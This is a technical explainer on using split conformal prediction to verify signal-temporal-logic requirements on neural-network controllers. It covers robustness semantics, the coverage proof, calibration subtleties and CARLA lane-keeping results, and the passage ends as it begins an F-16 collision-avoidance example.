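# Conformal prediction for verifying temporal-logic properties of learned controllers

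## Learned controllers, temporal-logic specifications and split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error bounds on the predictions of any model, even an opaque one, whatever the distribution of the data. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s. Control engineers have since used it to judge whether a machine controlled by a neural network will meet a safety requirement, and to state the probability that the judgement is wrong.

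A *learned controller* is a control policy obtained from data, for example by copying expert drivers (imitation learning) or by trial and error against a reward (reinforcement learning). The requirement for the machine it controls is written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for time, so that "always within the lane for the next 10 seconds" has one exact meaning. Engineers record a few hundred runs of the machine, compare a forecasting model's predictions with what happened on each run, and use the errors to bound the error on the next run.

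Older verification methods, such as model checking and theorem proving, use a mathematical model of a system to prove properties of all its behaviours. The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the complexity of learned components as the main bottleneck for these methods. Statistical methods aim for a weaker guarantee that covers a fraction 1 − δ of the system's behaviours, where δ, the *failure probability*, is a small number that the engineer picks in advance.

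### Runs as draws from an unknown distribution

For a given controller, stretch of road and method of choosing the car's starting position, each run produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states X(0), X(1), X(2), … that the car passes through. No two runs are identical, because the starting position varies and a random disturbance, such as a gust, a noisy sensor or a steering motor that overshoots, enters at every step. The states follow X(t+1) = f(X(t), w(t)), where w(t) is the disturbance. The function f combines the neural network with the physics of the car, and nobody can write it in a form that a proof could use.

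Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, therefore do not analyze f. They treat the whole closed loop of controller, vehicle and environment as one unknown probability distribution D over trajectories, with each run a single draw from D. They assume nothing about the shape of D and require only a set of independent recorded runs.

This setup works for any controller that someone can run often enough. However, D is specific to one controller under one set of conditions. If an engineer retrains the network or moves the car to a wet road, the distribution changes, and the old recordings don't automatically provide a guarantee for the new one.

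### Before the run and during it

An engineer can ask two different questions about D. *Offline verification* is done before deployment to find out what share of all the controller's runs satisfies the specification. *Runtime verification* is done while the car is moving to find out whether the current run will satisfy the specification, given its first t steps.

A good answer to the offline question may be of little help in predicting whether the current run will satisfy the specification. A controller certified to satisfy its specification with probability 0.99 can still be in the middle of a run that violates it. Lindemann and colleagues illustrate this with ten runs of a simulated process whose signal should stay between 0 and 3 from step 150 to step 250. The offline answer is a probability of 0.5, but by step 100, forecasts of the individual runs support a more confident answer for each.

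Classical runtime verification considers every possible continuation of the observed states. The monitor returns "satisfied" if all continuations satisfy the formula, "violated" if all violate it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For a lane-keeping requirement, the verdict is usually inconclusive, because a car in the middle of its lane can still leave it later. *Predictive runtime verification* replaces the set of all continuations with a forecast. A *trajectory predictor*, often a recurrent neural network that reads the observed states in sequence, predicts the future states, and the monitor evaluates the formula on the observed and predicted states together. The resulting verdict is nearly always conclusive but sometimes wrong, so it needs an error bound.

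### Signal temporal logic and robustness

The specifications are formulas of *signal temporal logic* (STL), a language for requirements on real-valued signals over time. The simplest formulas are predicates. A predicate μ is true at step t when some function h of the state at that step is at least zero. For a car whose distance from the lane centre is c, the predicate |c| ≤ 2.25 has h = 2.25 − |c|. Larger formulas combine predicates using "not", "and" and "until", where "φ until ψ" over an interval means that ψ becomes true at some step within the interval and φ holds up to then. The operator "since" is the counterpart of "until" for the past. Other operators are shorthand, such as "eventually φ" for "True until φ" and "always φ" for "not eventually not φ".

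A true-or-false verdict does not distinguish a car that barely stays in its lane from one that never strays from the centre. STL therefore also has a numerical semantics, in which the *robustness* ρ of a trajectory measures how strongly it satisfies or violates the formula. Robustness here does not mean resistance to disturbances. ρ is defined recursively, so the value of a formula at step t depends only on the values of its parts.

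| Formula | Reading | Robustness at step t |
|---|---|---|
| True | always true | +∞ |
| μ | h ≥ 0 | h(X(t)) |
| ¬φ | not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | φ until ψ | the largest value, over steps s from t+a to t+b, of: the smaller of ρ(ψ, s) and the lowest ρ(φ, ·) strictly between t and s |
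| F[a,b] φ | eventually φ | the largest ρ(φ, s) for s from t+a to t+b |
| G[a,b] φ | always φ | the smallest ρ(φ, s) for s from t+a to t+b |

The last two rows follow from the ones above. In "True until φ", True has the value +∞, so it never affects the minimum, and the result is the largest value of φ. For "always", negating φ before taking this maximum and then negating the result gives the smallest value of φ.

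If ρ is positive, the trajectory satisfies the formula. If ρ is negative, the negated formula has positive robustness, so the trajectory violates the original. If ρ is 0, the trajectory may satisfy or violate the formula. For example, a car exactly on the limit satisfies |c| ≤ 2.25 and violates its negation, but both formulas have robustness 0.

A car's distances from the lane centre over five steps might be 0.4, 1.1, 1.9, 1.4 and −0.7, where the minus sign means the car is on the other side of the centre. These distances are invented, but the limits 2.25 and 1.25 are among those Lindemann and colleagues set for their simulated cars.

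| Step | c | 2.25 − \|c\| | 1.25 − \|c\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
| 4 | −0.7 | 1.55 | 0.55 |

The robustness of G[0,4](|c| ≤ 2.25), "always within the lane", is the minimum of the third column, which is 0.35, at step 2. The car satisfies this requirement and would still satisfy it if every distance in the run were off by any amount less than 0.35. The robustness of F[2,4](|c| ≤ 1.25), "back near the centre at some point from step 2 to step 4", is the maximum of the last three entries of the fourth column (−0.65, −0.15 and 0.55), which is 0.55, at step 4. The conjunction of the two formulas has robustness 0.35, the smaller of the two values. The stricter requirement G[0,4](|c| ≤ 1.25) has robustness −0.65, so the car violates it.

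However, the minimum does not reflect how long a run stays near its worst value. A run that dips briefly to 1.9 and a run that stays close to 1.9 throughout both score 0.35. The minimum also has the units of h, so a conjunction of a distance in metres and an angle in radians compares quantities with no common scale, and the engineer's choice of scaling determines which of them sets the minimum.

Suppose the monitor has seen only steps 0 and 1, and the predictor forecasts distances of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.8 for the rest. On the combined trajectory, the lane formula has a predicted robustness of 0.75. The true value turns out to be 0.35, so the prediction was too high by 0.40. Conformal prediction provides, in advance, a bound that such errors almost never exceed. If that bound were 0.60, an engineer could have declared this run safe at step 1.

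The formula determines how many steps ahead the predictor must look. Each formula with bounded time intervals has a length, which is the number of steps after which its truth is settled. Nested operators add their lengths, so a formula requiring a run of 5 good steps to start within 5 steps has length 10. Lindemann and colleagues consider only bounded formulas so that the predictor has to look only a finite number of steps ahead.

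### The split conformal procedure

Conformal prediction has two main variants. The full version retrains the predictor for every candidate value of the unknown outcome, which is impractical when the outcome is a trajectory. The split version trains the predictor only once. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the split version to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues.

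1. Divide the runs into a training set and a *calibration set* of K runs. Train the predictor on the training set only.
2. Fix a *nonconformity score*, a rule that turns one run into one number for how wrong the prediction was. In the lane example it was predicted robustness minus true robustness.
3. Compute the score of each calibration run. Call the results R(1), …, R(K).
4. Sort the scores from small to large, compute the rank p = ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and let C be the p-th smallest score. If p is larger than K, set C = ∞.
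5. For a new run, whose score R(0) nobody knows yet, assert that R(0) ≤ C.

This assertion is guaranteed to be true with probability at least 1 − δ. In the lane example, rearranging it gives a statement about safety, that true robustness is at least predicted robustness minus C. This lower bound is positive whenever predicted robustness exceeds C.

The bound in step 4 must be infinite when there are too few calibration runs to guarantee a finite one. Suppose δ = 0.05 and there are 18 runs. A new score exceeds all 18 calibration scores with probability 1/19, or about 0.053. This is more than δ, so even the largest calibration score is not a valid bound. With 19 runs the probability is 1/20, which equals δ, so the largest score is valid. In general, a finite bound needs K ≥ (1−δ)/δ calibration runs, which is 19 for δ = 0.05, 99 for δ = 0.01 and 999 for δ = 0.001. Reaching the failure probabilities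 usual in aviation would take an enormous number of runs or a different method.

The same procedure works offline, without a predictor. The score of a run is its negated robustness. With K = 200 and δ = 0.05, the bound C is the negative of the tenth-lowest recorded robustness, so a new run has at least that tenth-lowest robustness with probability at least 0.95. If that value is positive, the engineer has an offline safety statement about the controller. This statement is the same for every run, and a monitor can improve on it only because its forecast changes with the run being monitored.

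### Why the bound holds

The proof is short and mostly counting, but it requires the data to be exchangeable. Random variables Z(1), …, Z(n) are *exchangeable* if, for every permutation σ of the indices, the list Z(σ(1)), …, Z(σ(n)) has the same joint distribution as the original list. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable variables need not be independent. For example, names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable, even though each draw changes which names can come next.

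Let T be the p-th smallest of the K+1 scores R(0), R(1), …, R(K), which include the new run's score, with p at most K.

The first step replaces C, the p-th smallest calibration score, with T, the p-th smallest score when R(0) is included. Adding a score to a list cannot raise its p-th smallest entry, so T ≤ C, and R(0) ≤ T implies R(0) ≤ C. If instead R(0) > T, removing R(0) from the list leaves the p-th smallest entry unchanged, so C = T and R(0) > C. The events R(0) ≤ C and R(0) ≤ T are therefore the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this the replacement lemma, and it holds for any numbers, random or not.

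The second step is to count the scores that are no larger than T. By the definition of T, at least p of the K+1 scores always are, so the expected number is also at least p. That expected number is the sum of the K+1 probabilities P(R(i) ≤ T), so the sum is at least p.

Only the third step uses exchangeability. T depends only on the unordered collection of scores, so swapping the new run with any calibration run does not change T. By exchangeability, the swap does not change the joint distribution of the scores either. Hence P(R(i) ≤ T) is the same for every i. These K+1 equal probabilities sum to at least p, so each is at least p/(K+1), which is at least 1 − δ by the choice of p. Taking i = 0 gives P(R(0) ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ, as claimed.

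If ties have probability zero, exactly p scores are no larger than T and the coverage is exactly p/(K+1), which exceeds 1 − δ by less than 1/(K+1). The coverage stays this close to its target even with a poor predictor, because the argument doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. But a poor predictor has large errors, which make C large, and the resulting bound is too wide to distinguish safe runs from unsafe ones.

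The rank formula uses K+1 because the proof ranks the new run together with the K calibration runs. For 200 runs and δ = 0.05, using K instead would give the 190th smallest score, since 190 is 95 per cent of 200, but the coverage would be only 190/201, or 94.5 per cent.

The third step requires that the new run be treated in the same way as the calibration runs. Training data must therefore stay out of the calibration set. The predictor was fitted to those runs, so its errors on them are likely to be too small, and the error on a new run would tend to rank above them. The textbook has an exercise on a subtler version of this mistake, which is also common. Suppose an engineer trains two predictors, keeps the one with the lower average error on the calibration set, and then calibrates it on the same set. The guarantee no longer holds, even though the data are exchangeable, because the choice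 of predictor depended on the calibration runs but not on the new run.

### A whole run as one data point

The states within a single trajectory are not exchangeable, because their order affects how likely they are. Suppose a car starts near the centre of its lane and drifts outward, so that its distances from the centre are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3. The same distances in reverse order describe a car that starts far out and recovers, and a controller that often produces one of these trajectories may almost never produce the other. The position at step 10 depends heavily on the position at step 9, so the forecast errors at different steps are also dependent.

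The steps within a run depend on one another, and reordering them would generally change their joint distribution, so the data point is the whole run. The score function maps each run to a single number. If the runs are independent draws from D, their scores are independent and identically distributed, so reordering the runs leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged.

Scoring whole runs requires a lot of data, since 200 runs of 1,000 steps contain 200,000 states but yield only 200 scores. Cutting one long drive into 200 pieces does not replace 200 separate runs, because neighbouring pieces share the weather, the traffic and the state of the car at the cut. The score must also be computed the same way on every run. If the monitor forecasts at step t of the new run, it must also forecast from only the first t steps of each calibration run. A bound computed for one value of t covers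 only the judgement at that step, not a whole series of judgements at successive steps.

The proof requires only that the runs be exchangeable, which is a weaker condition than independence. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that any mixture of exchangeable distributions is itself exchangeable. Suppose the grip of a test track varies from day to day, and an engineer collects all the calibration runs and the new run on a single day. The runs are dependent because they share that day's grip, but their joint distribution does not depend on their order, so the bound holds. If the engineer instead calibrates on Monday and makes the new run on Tuesday, the new run is no longer exchangeable with the others, and the guarantee is lost. Some methods recover a guarantee in that situation by assuming a limit on how far the distribution has shifted.

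### What the probability averages over

The figure 1 − δ is a *marginal coverage* guarantee. Under the survey's definition, the probability is over the random draw of all K+1 runs, so it averages over both the K calibration runs and the new run. An engineer might prefer to hold these fixed.

The guarantee averages over all kinds of run, so it can hold even if the bound often fails on one kind. Suppose that one run in ten enters a sharp bend, where the predictor is poor, and that the bound fails on half of these runs and never on the others. The total failure rate is 5 per cent, which satisfies the guarantee with δ = 0.05. Mode-conditional coverage addresses this by giving a separate guarantee for each way a run can go. The same arithmetic applies to the monitor's verdicts. If it declares only a tenth of all runs safe, half of those declarations could be wrong without violating the theorem.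 The guarantee also does not hold separately for each observed beginning of a run, and Lindemann and colleagues note that the probabilities in their runtime method are unconditional. Exact coverage for every individual starting situation is not achievable without further assumptions.

The other average is over calibration sets. In practice, an engineer records one calibration set, computes C from it and uses that value from then on. The true coverage of C, meaning the share of all future runs whose score is at most C, is then fixed too. It could be 0.92, 0.95 or 0.97, depending on which runs happened to be recorded. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, describe the standard guarantee as a statement about the mean of this random coverage across calibration sets, not about its spread.

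If the scores are independent and have a continuous distribution, the spread of the true coverage can be calculated exactly. Let F be the distribution function of the score, so that the true coverage of C is F(C). A continuous random variable put through its own distribution function becomes uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The values F(R(1)), …, F(R(K)) are therefore K independent uniform numbers, and F(C), the p-th smallest of them, follows the Beta(p, K+1−p) distribution whatever F is. Its mean is p/(K+1), which agrees with the rank argument. Its variance is p(K+1−p) / ((K+1)²(K+2)), which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K, so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many runs.

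The lane-keeping experiments of Lindemann and colleagues use K = 200 and δ = 0.05. The rank is ⌈201 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈190.95⌉ = 191, so C is the 191st smallest score, or the tenth largest. Coverage across calibration sets follows Beta(191, 10), with mean 191/201 ≈ 0.950 and standard deviation 0.015. True coverage is below 0.95 for about 45 per cent of calibration sets, below 0.93 for about 10 per cent, and below 0.92 for about 3.7 per cent. These shortfalls are tolerable for most purposes, but smaller calibration sets are riskier. Ramos and colleagues work out the case of 30 calibration scores and a target of 0.9, where coverage drops below 0.85 with probability about 0.15 and below 0.80 with probability about 0.04.

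An engineer who needs more than average coverage over calibration sets can require that, with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set, the true coverage is at least 1 − δ. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) recounts that Vovk obtained a result of this kind in 2012 from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average strays from its expectation. The survey's version raises the quantile level from 1 − δ to 1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)). With K = 200 and δ = β = 0.05, the correction is 0.087, which raises the level above 1 and makes the bound infinite, although the survey presents the change as a slight modification of the standard method. A variant for small δ adds 0.069 and fails in the same way. At the same δ and β, the first version needs about 640 runs to give a finite bound.

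The Beta distribution does much better because it is exact. If the engineer takes the 196th smallest score instead of the 191st, the chance that true coverage falls below 0.95 drops from 45 per cent to under 3 per cent, with the same 200 runs. Hoeffding's inequality is loose in this range. For K = 200, it bounds the probability of coverage below 0.93 by 0.85, while the exact probability is 0.10. One can also invert the calculation to find how many runs a given guarantee requires. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does so with the inverse of the Beta distribution function, for bounds on the set of states that a system can reach. If the engineer uses the largest score as the bound, 59 runs are enough for δ = β = 0.05.

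These refinements need stronger assumptions than the rank argument, which required only exchangeable scores. The derivation of the Beta distribution used independent scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that ties between scores can only increase coverage.

The difference between the two kinds of guarantee also matters when testing them. A faithful test of marginal coverage needs a fresh calibration set for every test run. The survey does this 500 times for a simulated robot with noisy sensors and finds coverage of 0.963, 0.947 and 0.957 with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration points, all within ordinary sampling error of the target 0.95. This is impractical with real vehicles or slow simulators, so experimenters usually compute C once and test it on about a hundred further runs. The result then depends on the random draw of both the calibration set and the test set. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample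 Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that the number of test runs within the bound follows a Beta-Binomial distribution. For K = 200, δ = 0.05 and 100 test runs, the expected number is 95 and the standard deviation is 2.7, compared with 2.2 if the true coverage were exactly 0.95. A count of 91 or 92 is therefore not evidence against the theorem, and a count of 99 does not indicate an especially good predictor.

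## Two neural lane-keeping controllers: calibrating the predicted degree of satisfaction

The simplest way to apply split conformal prediction to a temporal-logic requirement is to calibrate the predicted robustness, which Lindemann and colleagues call the direct method. A monitor forecasts the rest of the run, computes the robustness of the forecast and subtracts a margin C, based on how much the forecasts overestimated robustness on the calibration runs. If the result is still positive, the monitor certifies the run. Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on two neural networks that steer a simulated car through a long left turn.

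### The controllers and their runs

Both controllers come from the offline study *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which trained four networks in the driving simulator CARLA. A conventional controller holds the car at 20 km/h, so the network chooses only the steering angle. CARLA's built-in steering controller served as the expert.

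The *imitation controller* is a network with one layer of 20 neurons, trained to reproduce the expert's steering angle from the state of the car, which includes its distance from the lane centre, error in orientation, speed and the rate at which the road bends. A known weakness of imitation is that small steering errors carry the car into states the expert never visited, for which the network has no examples. The researchers left this uncorrected because they wanted to compare the risks of different controllers, not build the best one.

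The *barrier controller* uses a control barrier function, which assigns each state a number that is positive inside a chosen safe region and negative outside it. A controller that limits how fast this number falls keeps the car inside the region. The researchers learned the function from the expert's runs, using a network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons.

The other two networks received only partial information and drove badly. The runtime study does not specify which two of the four networks it reuses, but its description fits the pair with full information, so the comparisons below assume it used that pair.

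Each run starts at a random position and angle, up to 1 metre from the lane centre and up to 0.4 radians, and random noise disturbs the steering throughout. Lindemann and colleagues split 1,000 runs per controller into 700 for training the trajectory predictor, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. CARLA runs in real time, so collecting more data would have been slow. They set δ = 0.05.

They monitored two formulas, where c is the distance from the lane centre in metres and the intervals are in seconds:

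- **Safety:** G[10,∞)(|c| ≤ 2.25). From 10 seconds on, the car stays within 2.25 metres of the centre.
- **Recovery:** G[10,∞)(|c| ≥ 1.25 ⟹ F[0,5] G[0,5](|c| ≤ 1.25)). From 10 seconds on, whenever the car is 1.25 metres or more from the centre, a stretch of 5 seconds within 1.25 metres begins in the next 5 seconds.

The method requires bounded formulas, but these have no upper time limit as written. Every recording is finite, so in practice "always" means until the recording ends.

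The first 10 seconds are left out because they test how the controller copes with a bad starting position. With those seconds included, the barrier controller stayed within 2.25 metres in only 86.3 per cent of the 1,000 offline runs, compared with 97.5 per cent for the imitation controller. From 10 seconds on, the barrier controller stayed within the limit in every run.

### From a forecast to a certificate

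The trajectory predictor is an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent neural network that updates an internal memory at each step. It forecasts at one fixed step t, which is 273 for the imitation controller and 190 for the barrier controller. The steps differ because the two sets of recordings have different sampling times, but both correspond to roughly the same place in the turn.

Call the robustness of the observed and forecast states together ρ̂ and the robustness of the actual run ρ. As in the earlier lane example, the nonconformity score is

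R = ρ̂ − ρ.

A positive score means that the forecast was too optimistic. Only this error is dangerous here, so an upper bound on R is enough.

The observed states enter ρ̂ unchanged, so only the forecast can cause an error. The safety formula depends only on the worst moment. The score is therefore zero if the car's closest approach to the limit occurs by step t and the forecast predicts no closer one, even if every later predicted position is wrong.

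C is the 191st smallest of the 200 calibration scores, so

P(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C) ≥ 0.95.

The monitor certifies the run as satisfying the formula when the lower bound ρ̂ − C is positive, that is, when ρ̂ > C.

A constant bias in the predictor has no effect on the verdicts. If the predictor overestimates robustness by an extra 0.3 on every run, all the scores rise by 0.3 and so does C, so the monitor certifies the same runs as before. If the predictor is pessimistic enough, C is negative and the monitor can correctly certify a run whose forecast violates the formula. Variation in the errors from run to run makes the monitor more conservative, because C has to cover the most over-optimistic forecasts and applies to all the others as well.

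The LSTM forecasts positions rather than robustness, so the same network works for both formulas. Lindemann and colleagues present this as a major advantage over earlier methods, which train a new predictor for each specification. A new formula still needs its own C, but computing it only requires scoring the same 200 recordings again. An engineer who relies on both lower bounds at once faces a failure probability of up to 10 per cent, since each can fail in 5 per cent of runs. Calibrating the conjunction of the two formulas as a single formula keeps the total at 5 per cent.

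### The test runs

The table combines the test results with the satisfaction rates from the offline study. The last column is 100 minus the column before it.

| Formula | Controller | Satisfied offline, of 1,000 runs | Bound held, of 100 test runs | "If certified, then satisfied" held, of 100 | Certified but violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Imitation | 975 | 95 | 99 | 1 |
| Safety | Barrier | 1,000 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
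| Recovery | Imitation | 703 | 98 | 99 | 1 |
| Recovery | Barrier | 974 | 92 | 98 | 2 |

The fourth column tests the conformal guarantee that R ≤ C in at least 95 per cent of runs. The bound failed in 20 of 400 judgements, or 5 per cent, although the judgements come from only 200 runs. The counts of 92 and 98 are within the ordinary spread for a single calibration set. In a later test of the direct method on a simulated aircraft, the survey by Lindemann and colleagues drew a fresh calibration set 500 times and found coverage of 0.934, which is slightly low but within two standard errors of 0.95.

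The fifth column counts the runs for which the statement "if the monitor certifies the run, then the run satisfies the formula" is true. The statement is trivially true of every run that the monitor doesn't certify, so a monitor that never certified anything would score 100 out of 100 in every row. Lindemann and colleagues do not state how many runs their monitor certified, so we can't tell from these counts whether it was accurate or just never certified a run.

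At the other extreme, a monitor that certified every run would be wrong whenever the controller violated the formula. At the offline rates, it would score about 97 or 98 for the imitation controller's safety, 100 for the barrier controller's safety and 97 for the barrier controller's recovery. The violation rate in these three cases is already below δ, so certifying every run would meet a 5 per cent limit on wrong certificates without any forecasting. Only the imitation controller's recovery is a real test, because about 30 per cent of its runs violate the formula. In 100 of these runs, the monitor certified just one that violated it. This is good evidence that the monitor avoids certifying runs that violate the formula, but it doesn't show how many of the runs that satisfy it are certified.

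The results for the barrier controller's recovery are less reassuring. At the offline violation rate, 100 test runs should contain two or three violations. The monitor certified two violating runs, so it may have missed most of the violations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't separately limit errors among violating runs.

The paper shows the values of C only as lines in histograms. For safety, C is smaller for the barrier controller. Lindemann and colleagues suggest that this is because the barrier controller's distance from the centre varies less, which makes it easier to predict. For recovery, C is relatively small for both controllers, but so is the robustness it is compared with. The confidence bounds reported by Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues imply that average robustness for safety is about 0.43 metres with the imitation controller and 0.99 metres with the barrier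 controller, but only about 0.05 metres for recovery with either. A margin of 10 centimetres would hardly matter for safety, but it could prevent a large share of the runs that do recover from being certified.

### What one certificate means

Lindemann and colleagues state their theorem in the form that a run satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − δ if ρ̂ > C. However, the theorem does not establish that a run has at most a 5 per cent chance of violating the formula once the monitor has certified it.

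Suppose that a certified run violates the formula. Certification means ρ̂ > C and violation means ρ ≤ 0, so ρ̂ − ρ > C and the conformal bound has failed on this run. Every certified violation is therefore a failure of the bound, and the bound fails with probability at most δ. Hence

P(certified and violating) ≤ δ.

This limits how often the monitor issues a wrong certificate, counted over all runs. The rate of violation among certified runs is a different quantity. Dividing by the probability of certification gives

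P(violating, given certified) ≤ δ / P(certified).

The limit is 5 per cent if the monitor certifies every run, 10 per cent if it certifies half of them, and 0.05 / 0.20 = 25 per cent if it certifies 20 per cent. If it certifies 5 per cent of runs or fewer, its certificates have no guarantee.

The error rate among certified runs can be that high. Suppose the monitor certifies 200 of 1,000 runs, 50 of those 200 violate the formula, and the bound holds on all the other runs. The bound then fails on 50 of the 1,000 runs, which is exactly the permitted 5 per cent, but a quarter of the certificates are wrong.

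This division is derived from the theorem and does not appear in the paper. It is consistent with the paper's note that its probabilities are unconditional. The survey restates the theorem more safely, as the lower bound P(ρ ≥ ρ̂ − C) ≥ 1 − δ with no "if" clause. However, its surrounding text still calls a positive lower bound sufficient for satisfaction with probability 1 − δ.

A similar problem affects the choice of δ. Lindemann and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest δ at which ρ̂ still exceeds C, to get the strongest possible statement. But the theorem holds for a δ fixed in advance, and the value found this way, δ*, depends on the forecast. It behaves like a p-value. For any level *a* fixed beforehand, the probability that a run violates the formula and has δ* ≤ *a* is at most *a*. A δ* of 0.01 does not mean that this run has a 1 per cent chance of violation.

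An engineer can also estimate the violation rate among certified runs directly, by testing the finished monitor on fresh runs. If 60 independent certified runs contain no violation, the true rate is below 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But a monitor that certifies one run in five needs about 300 fresh runs to produce 60 certificates.

### Calibrating on the runs that look safe

Statisticians have studied the same problem under the name *selection-conditional coverage*, meaning a guarantee that holds among the cases a procedure picks out. In *Confidence on the Focal*, Jin and Ren (2024) describe an earlier analysis of drug-discovery data in which prediction sets with a nominal error rate of 1 per cent were wrong for more than 30 per cent of the compounds they marked as active. They note that, for a single test case, any marginally valid method already limits the probability of "selected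 and missed", which is the same limit as the one on "certified and violating" above. They too conclude that this limit leaves the selection problem unsolved.

Their remedy is to calibrate only on a reference set, made up of the calibration cases that would have led to the same selection if they had taken the place of the test case. Given the selection, those cases are still exchangeable with the test case, so the usual rank argument works within this set.

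The simplest version for a lane-keeping monitor selects runs whose predicted robustness ρ̂ exceeds a threshold b, fixed before calibration. The prediction uses only the observed part of the run, and Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the computation is much easier when selection depends only on observed features. The engineer discards every calibration run with ρ̂ ≤ b and computes a new margin C′ from the rest. Among runs with ρ̂ > b, the lower bound ρ̂ − C′ holds with probability at least 0.95.

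However, certifying only the selected runs with ρ̂ > C′ would be a further selection and would bring the problem back. Setting b high enough that C′ is almost always below it avoids this. Every selected run then has a positive lower bound, so no second selection is needed, and the violation rate among certified runs is at most about 5 per cent. Jin and Ren also treat the harder case in which the selection depends on a preliminary conformal bound, as it does when the monitor certifies runs with ρ̂ > C. Their method recalibrates the lower bound for those runs, but the new bound may be negative for some of them.

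Keeping only the runs that pass the threshold leaves less calibration data. If 20 per cent pass, about 40 of the 200 calibration runs remain, and C′ is the second-largest of their scores. If fewer than 19 runs remain, the margin is infinite.

### Limiting missed alarms

A safety monitor's most important error may be failing to warn before a violation. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) designs warning systems that are guaranteed to fail to warn in at most a fraction ε of the situations that turn out to be unsafe.

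Their method calibrates only on unsafe examples. For the lane-keeping car, the engineer would collect the calibration runs that violated the formula and record the predicted robustness of each. The monitor warns unless a new run's predicted robustness is higher than that of nearly all these violating runs. A new run that will violate the formula is exchangeable with the recorded violations, so its predicted robustness rarely ranks near the top.

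To guarantee ε = 0.05 without warning about everything, the method needs more than 19 unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues find that about 30 are enough for good results. They tested it on two real driving datasets, using an existing model to predict other road users' movements. In many of their setups, the missed-alarm guarantee held and false alarms occurred in less than 1 per cent of safe situations.

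The CARLA data could support this guarantee in only one of the four cases. At the offline rates, the imitation controller would violate the recovery formula in about 59 of 200 calibration runs, which is enough, but the safety formula in only about five. The barrier controller would violate recovery in about five runs and safety in none. Luo and colleagues prove that a rank-based warning system with T unsafe examples has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1+T)ε. With five examples and ε = 0.05, the system would raise false alarms on at least 70 per cent of safe runs.

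Where there are enough unsafe examples, the missed-alarm guarantee also gives a tighter bound than the direct method on violations that occur without a warning. The probability that a run violates the formula and gets no warning is at most ε times the overall violation rate. For the imitation controller's recovery, this bound is 0.05 × 0.297, or about 1.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the direct method. If 20 per cent of runs get no warning, at most 7.4 per cent of those runs violate the formula, compared with 25 per cent under the direct method. This calculation uses Bayes' rule and the offline violation rate, so it is only as reliable as that rate.

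### Checking at every step

The guarantees so far for the lane-keeping monitor each cover a single judgement at a step fixed in advance. A real monitor would repeat its forecast as the car moves and might certify the run as soon as ρ̂ exceeds C. It would then have many chances to be wrong, because each check has its own 5 per cent chance of failure even if C is recalibrated for every step. The first forecast to exceed C is also more likely than a typical one to be too high.

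One solution is to divide δ among the checks. With ten checks, each gets a failure probability of 0.005, and the probability that any of the ten bounds fails is at most 0.05. A finite bound at δ = 0.005 requires at least 199 calibration runs, so the 200 CARLA runs are just enough, and C at each check is the largest score at that step. A hundred checks would require at least 1,999 runs. Lindemann and colleagues divide δ the same way in their indirect method, which needs bounds on many future states at once.

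Dividing δ is more conservative than necessary when failures tend to occur together, for example because a forecast that is too optimistic at one step is also too optimistic at the next. Luo and colleagues discuss this dependence for successive snippets of one drive. Each snippet can be exchangeable with the calibration data, so that each warning has the promised error rate, even if errors within the drive are correlated. They argue that this correlation matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but matters more to a company with a large fleet, which could see many failures at once. In their two driving datasets, the failures were not highly correlated.

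The alternative is to score each run by the largest value of ρ̂ − ρ at any step where the monitor makes a forecast. The 191st smallest of the 200 scores is then a margin that holds at every check simultaneously with probability at least 0.95, so the monitor can stop at any step. But a single margin has to allow for the early forecasts, which are usually the worst, and may be far too large for the late ones. An engineer can reduce this problem by dividing the error at each step by a typical error for that step, measured on separate runs before calibration, and multiplying the margin by that typical error when the monitor uses it. The probability that a run violates the formula and receives a certificate at any step is then at most 5 per cent, and the violation rate among certified runs is at most 0.05 divided by the share of runs that are ever certified.

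## An F-16 collision-avoidance manoeuvre: calibrating the predicted states

The direct method used for the lane-keeping cars reduces each run to one number, the error in its predicted robustness. If the resulting bound is negative, the engineer knows that the monitor can't certify the run, but not which requirement may be violated or when. Lindemann and colleagues therefore propose a second, *indirect method*, which calibrates the forecast of every future state and uses the results to bound the robustness. They tried both methods on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft performing a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground.

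### A ball around each predicted state

At step t, the predictor forecasts the next H states, where H is the *prediction horizon*. Each future step τ has its own nonconformity score, the distance between the actual state and the forecast:

R(τ) = ‖x(τ) − x̂(τ)‖.

The engineer uses the K calibration runs to compute a separate conformal bound C(τ) for each step τ. The states within C(τ) of the forecast form a ball, which is an interval for a single quantity such as altitude.

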